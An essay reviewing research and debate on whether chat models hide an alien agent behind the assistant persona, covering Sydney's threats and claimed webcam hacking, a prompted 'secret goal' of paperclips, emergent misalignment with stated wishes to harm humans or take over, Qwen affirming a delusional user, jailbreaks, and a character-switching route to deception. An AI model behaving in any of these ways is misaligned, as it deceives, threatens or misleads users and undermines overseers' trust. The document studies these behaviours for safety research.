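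Robert_AIZI then tried to show that a single underlying goal would be meaningless. Robert_AIZI described a superintelligent model that becomes a benevolent ruler if the first word of its prompt has an even number of letters, and turns the world into paperclips if the number is odd, and asked what the shoggoth behind it would want. Fernandez answered with an imaginary agent that loves making little balls move according to Newton's laws, which they would not otherwise obey. Arranged in one way, the balls act out a creature that wants to take over the ball world. After a slight change, they act out one that wants only a pint of chocolate ice cream. In both cases, the agent moving the balls has the same goal of making them obey the laws.

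I think this is a good answer to the paperclip example, because it shows that very different characters are compatible with one underlying goal. But it does not show that such a goal exists. We know about the agent in the ball world only because Fernandez put it there, and the balls would move exactly the same way if Newton's laws simply held, with no agent. janus's point about additional hypotheses applies here, and Fernandez did not really disagree about existing models, which he thought were probably not mind-like enough to have separate goals and beliefs. He expected a much better predictor to have them, and said that its goal could be "pretty much anything".

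Robert_AIZI also raised an objection summed up by the slogan "Reward is not the optimization target". Training makes a network predict better but does not give it a desire to predict, and a model in use has no contact with the training score, so we needn't worry that it will produce easy text for itself to predict. Fernandez agreed that the goal would not literally be next-token prediction. This agreement is not very reassuring for anyone worried about safety, since it rules out one specific goal but leaves the actual goal unknown.

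Another commenter argued that the danger lies in the process that selects and runs the characters. To predict efficiently, this process must selectively work out some parts of a situation in more detail than others, and it must be at least as capable as the cleverest character it can produce. If it reached human-level general intelligence, the commenter argued, its habits of selection would turn into goals, and it could use any character as a puppet. Robert_AIZI asked for evidence and pointed out that physics produces human minds without being one. The commenter admitted that there was "nothing decisive one way or another", but replied that physics is wasteful. It doesn't model the larger patterns it produces, and it doesn't have to predict them with limited computation.

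I think the commenter has the stronger argument on this point, and janus's remarks about the window machine help explain why. If the network does much of its characters' thinking, the fact that physics has no mind is weak evidence that the network has none. The other step in the commenter's argument is much weaker. Nobody in the thread explained how habits of selection would become goals, and a process can be very good at choosing characters without preferring any particular outcome in the world. Someone else argued that a complex alien mind is unlikely because it would use up capacity that training could otherwise spend on reducing errors. That argument only counts against an agent whose thinking doesn't improve the predictions.

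Part of the disagreement was about the word "goal". As one commenter pointed out, people sometimes say that a model has a goal when they mean only that its behavior reliably has a certain effect. A river has a goal in this sense, since it reliably reaches the sea. Others mean that the model contains a representation of a target, compares it with its input, and acts on the difference, roughly as a thermostat does with temperature. Next-token prediction easily counts as a goal in the first sense. The hidden-agent reading requires something like the second, and a description of the network's behavior can't establish that such a mechanism exists inside it.

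Robert_AIZI described behavior that would at least count as evidence of an agent behind the mask. An AI that secretly wanted paperclips might play many characters, but it would always be nudging the world toward paperclips, much as an ambitious actor uses every role to become famous. Nobody in the thread gave an example of a language model doing this.

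## What appears when the assistant character slips?

Chat models sometimes stop behaving like the polite assistant, and the two accounts of what lies behind that character predict different replacements. If there is a hidden agent, the same goals should appear whenever the assistant disappears, whatever the surrounding text. janus's simulator view predicts that the replacement should fit the surrounding text and change with it. The most famous slips don't show which prediction is correct, because nobody varied the text in a controlled way.

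### Sydney and the secret paperclips

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 with instructions that called the character Sydney. Most of its answers were ordinary, but Will Petillo, introducing an interview about simulator theory, recalls some that were not. Sydney threatened a user after learning his name and recognizing him as someone who tested chatbots for weaknesses. It refused to admit a simple mistake and insisted it had been a "good Bing". It also claimed to have hacked its developers' webcams.

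janus thought the instructions explained a lot. They told Sydney not to discuss life, sentience or emotions, and not to disagree with the user. What did people expect from such a prompt, janus asked, except a character who needs that much constraint and "probably despises its chains"? The idea is that prohibitions are evidence about who is speaking. People seldom write down rules like these for someone who has no wish to break them, so a model that continues text plausibly may supply the wish.

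But a hidden agent might resent the rules too, so the outbursts fit both accounts. A better test would be to give the same model a prompt without the prohibitions. If the resentment disappeared, the prompt had probably caused it. If it stayed, the cause would be something more lasting, possibly a hidden agent or a character fixed by training.

A later example shows how easily text can produce a confession. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and began its private reasoning for it with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", reasoned about how to keep this hidden, and then gave the user a harmless answer. It seems to have filled in the blank with the best-known answer, though taken at face value the output is what believers in a hidden agent fear. The researchers had supplied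 the premise that there was a secret, and paperclips are the stock example of a bad goal in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues also find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training would have rewarded that particular goal.

### Base model mode

Sometimes no character appears, and the chat model continues text as a base model would. One can call this base model mode. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a user's turn in a chat. The model added a closing quotation mark and went on with the technical metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code, as though the request had been a line in such a file.

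This can also happen inside a chat. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a programmer's placeholder for text to be filled in later, it replied with many lines of a Python script for querying Anthropic's models. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers asked a chatbot to repeat a single word many times, and its output eventually degenerated into text resembling its training data.

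If the assistant were an agent's disguise, these would be good moments for the agent to do something of its own, and it is hard to see what it would gain from writing notebook metadata. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against strong versions of the masked-shoggoth view. The evidence is not decisive, because someone could argue that predicting text is itself a mask, which the agent already wore as a base model. That position is hard to refute only because its predictions no longer differ from those of the simulator view.

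Some of the assistant's habits survive outside chats. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plain document containing the heading of an anthrax recipe, one completed step and the number of the next. A pure predictor should continue the list, but the model changed the subject every time. Training had affected text the assistant wasn't supposed to be writing, as it had with the coin that tended to land on the assistant's preferred task. A believer in the shoggoth can say that the network itself has absorbed the assistant's preferences. Someone who sees the network as an operating system can answer that the assistant's traits have leaked into everything the network writes, which Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage". The anthrax result rules out a predictor unchanged by training but doesn't favor either explanation.

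### The model that learned to write insecure code

Emergent misalignment is a more dramatic slip, which researchers produced on purpose. In 2025 Betley and colleagues took well-behaved chat models and trained them further on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, recounts that the models then behaved in toxic ways on general prompts unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. According to Marks and colleagues, models trained this way expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world.

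The controls weaken the case that the training knocked off the mask. Training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. Later work found the same when the user in each example explicitly asked for insecure code. If writing bad code simply damaged the mask, the reason for writing it shouldn't matter so much.

The reason for a security hole matters if training selects a character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant is 99% likely to be conscientious and 1% likely to be malicious. A conscientious programmer leaves a hole by accident 5% of the time, and a malicious programmer leaves one 50% of the time. Each unrequested hole then multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so three holes raise them from 1:99 to 1000:99, a probability of about 91%. If the user asked for the hole, both programmers would write it, so the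 odds would not change. Real training may not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the calculation matches the result of the controls.

Researchers have also looked inside the models, often with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. At each layer of a language model, the state for each token is a long list of numbers that is hard for people to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list by adding a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a "feature", and many correspond to something a person can name, such as sarcasm or dogs. Researchers can then steer the model by adding a feature's direction to the state, or subtracting it, while the model writes. If the text changes accordingly, the feature influences the behavior and isn't merely correlated with it.

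In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found what they called a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, which could push the original model toward misalignment. The training documents that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded strongly to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that tried to change the assistant's persona.

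*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four models whose parameters are public. Training on misaligned data strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Steering single features made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of cases and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

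The mask metaphor is therefore half right, because the assistant's identity does weaken. But the character that replaces it resembles a villain from human writing, which can be explained without an inscrutable alien. The method has a limitation, though. Marks and colleagues point out that features a model keeps from its original training may be easier to interpret than features it acquires later. If so, researchers will find familiar characters more readily than anything unfamiliar.

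### Pushing a model away from the assistant

Instead of waiting for the assistant to slip, one can measure how far a model has moved from it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked each role 240 questions under five different prompts, which made 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the model's internal states over the answers that really were in character. Then they did the same for the model's ordinary answers and subtracted:

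Assistant Axis = average state as the assistant − average state across the roles

This direction closely matched the main way the roles differed from each other, which was very similar in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were near the assistant's end, and bards and ghosts were at the other. "Eldritch" and "leviathan", about the closest roles on the list to a shoggoth, were among the least like the assistant in Qwen, along with poet, pirate and comedian.

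When Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the assistant, different models took on different kinds of identity. Qwen tended to become human. Asked where it came from while playing an economist, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama was evenly split. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma both turned mystical and theatrical. Some theatricality is expected, because the steering direction points toward the average of all the roles, many of them prophets, bards and ghosts, so it need not be a sign of the shoggoth. Results from the base models also suggest a human source. Steering them toward the assistant's end produced more therapists and consultants, and fewer speakers who described a religious or spiritual purpose.

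Models also drifted without any steering. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant character when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen told a user whose ideas were increasingly delusional and whose family was worried, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

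The measurements fit the simulator view better than the idea of an agent gradually emerging. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore depended more on what the user had just written than on where it had been before. Practical questions could also bring the assistant back. Qwen had been playing a broker who dealt in inside information. After some ordinary requests for explanations, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. However, each message also reflects the conversation before it, so the two influences are not fully separate.

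Distance from the assistant does not in itself mean malice. An angel and a demon were about equally far away, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Still, harmful answers were very rare near the assistant's end, and Lu and colleagues used this to build a safeguard:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's state, v is the axis (taken to have length one), ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the state lies toward the assistant, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If ⟨h, v⟩ is above τ, the formula changes nothing. If τ is 5 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v to h, which raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 5. In Qwen and Llama, this removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers to jailbreaks without lowering scores on tests of ability.

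The models were mid-sized and lacked the long reasoning of newer systems, and the users were simulated. Within those limits, the results support the idea of a weakly anchored character better than the idea of an agent waiting for a chance to act.

### Who is playing the dog?

A user can also ask the assistant to play someone else. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study what remains of the assistant when this happens. They worked mainly with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and compared 7,500 ordinary replies, 5,000 stories and 30,000 replies in one of four roles: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. They kept features that appeared regularly and differed between these settings, then strengthened and weakened each one on 12 test prompts. Another AI model described the effects, and the researchers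 checked them by hand.

The roles had many of the assistant's traits. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every role, including Poppy. A feature for being an artificial system was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples, depending on the role. Characters in stories almost entirely lacked the assistant's traits. So a dog in a roleplay is partly the assistant playing a dog, unlike a dog in a story.

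This seems to support the idea of a player behind the roles, which janus had called an unnecessary hypothesis. But the player here would be the assistant, and the hidden-agent reading requires something behind the assistant too. Danilov and colleagues discarded features that were about equally active in all the settings, which was sensible for comparing speakers but meant the study could not have detected an agent behind every character.

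They also found features that separate speaking as a character, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode, from describing one. One of these features was active in all the stories and in nearly all samples for three of the four roles, but in only 4.3% of ordinary replies. Suppressing it often turned the character back into an assistant explaining how it would play the part. In ordinary chats, the feature was active more often when users expressed strong emotion, reaching 23% for stress and 16.2% for anger. The replies sometimes became theatrical, with stage directions. Perhaps something similar happened when users argued with Sydney, but nobody has run this analysis on that model.

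### The same caution in every character

A neutral simulator should let a ruthless character be ruthless. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, tested this with 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts. They stopped each one roughly 50% to 70% of the way through, gave the characters' personalities, memories and goals to a language model, and let the characters continue with nobody directing the plot. Six models from different companies each played all 40 stories. Zhang and colleagues represent a character's choice as a product:

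π(a | c, h) ∝ q(a | c, h) · w(a | h)

The left side is the probability of action a, given the character c and the story so far, h. The factor q is how strongly the character calls for that action, and w is how readily the model produces it regardless of the character. For a perfectly neutral simulator, w would be the same for every action.

To estimate the model's share, Zhang and colleagues went back to 3,846 decisions and removed the character's personality and goals, leaving only a name, a location and factual memories. An AI judge rated each action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line, such as by force or deception. They based their main results on the 2,824 decisions by characters who had consistently answered interview questions as themselves.

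In about three-quarters of decisions, the model without the personality already did something the personality would accept. The personality demonstrably changed how forceful the action was in only 7% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. Where the two disagreed, the model alone was usually more cautious. Its action was weaker than the character called for in about one decision in six and stronger in about one in ten. One character, Isolde, said in every interview that her supremacy came before any moral restraint, but she backed down when her personality called for force, and so did the model without her personality.

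Only seven of the 240 continuations ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. Some of this gap may come from the setup, since the same OpenAI model decided the consequences of actions in every run. This problem affects the comparison of single decisions less, because that comparison holds the situation fixed.

So w is not constant, and these models are not neutral simulators. But the cause may be assistant training rather than an agent controlling them that prefers quiet stories. All six models had gone through that training, and Zhang and colleagues call the behavior without a personality the "post-trained assistant default". A character who keeps some of the assistant's caution would also fit what Danilov and colleagues found in roleplay. Running the same stories on base models would show how much of the caution was there before assistant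 training.

### Where the positions stand

In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that the assistant slips so easily because the prompts that first turned base models into assistants described a character that did not exist in the training text, and left most of that character undefined. To fill the gaps, models draw on their training text, which increasingly includes writing about earlier chatbots and about how AI might go wrong.

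Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with most of this but doubted that discussing future misalignment does much to cause it. He replied that such text might slightly shift the odds between a good and a bad character, but that later training has far more influence. In response, janus was more concerned with how developers do that training. If models that have read about Sydney tend to act like Sydney, and developers respond by penalizing any mention of it, the model would probably still know about Sydney and would learn to hide this. Later models might then pick up the idea that all chatbots secretly have "Sydney-nature" and have learned to conceal it. janus would rather train a model to acknowledge Sydney's influence and explain why it behaves differently, without rejecting Sydney's good qualities, which janus said include empathy and a willingness to call out mistakes.

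janus is describing a danger here, not reporting a discovery. Even so, it is a notable addition to "Simulators", because something really would be hiding behind the assistant. It would be a character that the model had learned from text about chatbots, and training would have taught it to hide. This is closer to the human-like "actor" that Marks and colleagues describe than to the shoggoth.

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues described Anthropic's version, the "persona selection model", in which later training selects and refines one of the base model's many characters. They expect this to explain much of what chat models do, because adapting an existing character is an easier way to satisfy the training than building a new agent. They are unsure whether it explains everything.

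Their most useful example falls between the shoggoth and the simulator. In it, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, but it could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Marks and colleagues point out that the system would then deceive its users even though neither character lied. The deception would come from the mechanism, possibly a very simple one, that chooses between the characters, so checking each character's honesty would not detect it.

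Marks and colleagues also accept that the balance could change. Networks that start with random settings have learned superhuman Go by reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on, so training can create goal-directed behavior from scratch. Developers greatly expanded this kind of training for language models in 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less accurate, although they call this an intuitive impression. A commenter pointed to a different risk from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, in which heavy training on long tasks gradually changes what the assistant means by words like "honest" until the original character is unrecognizable.
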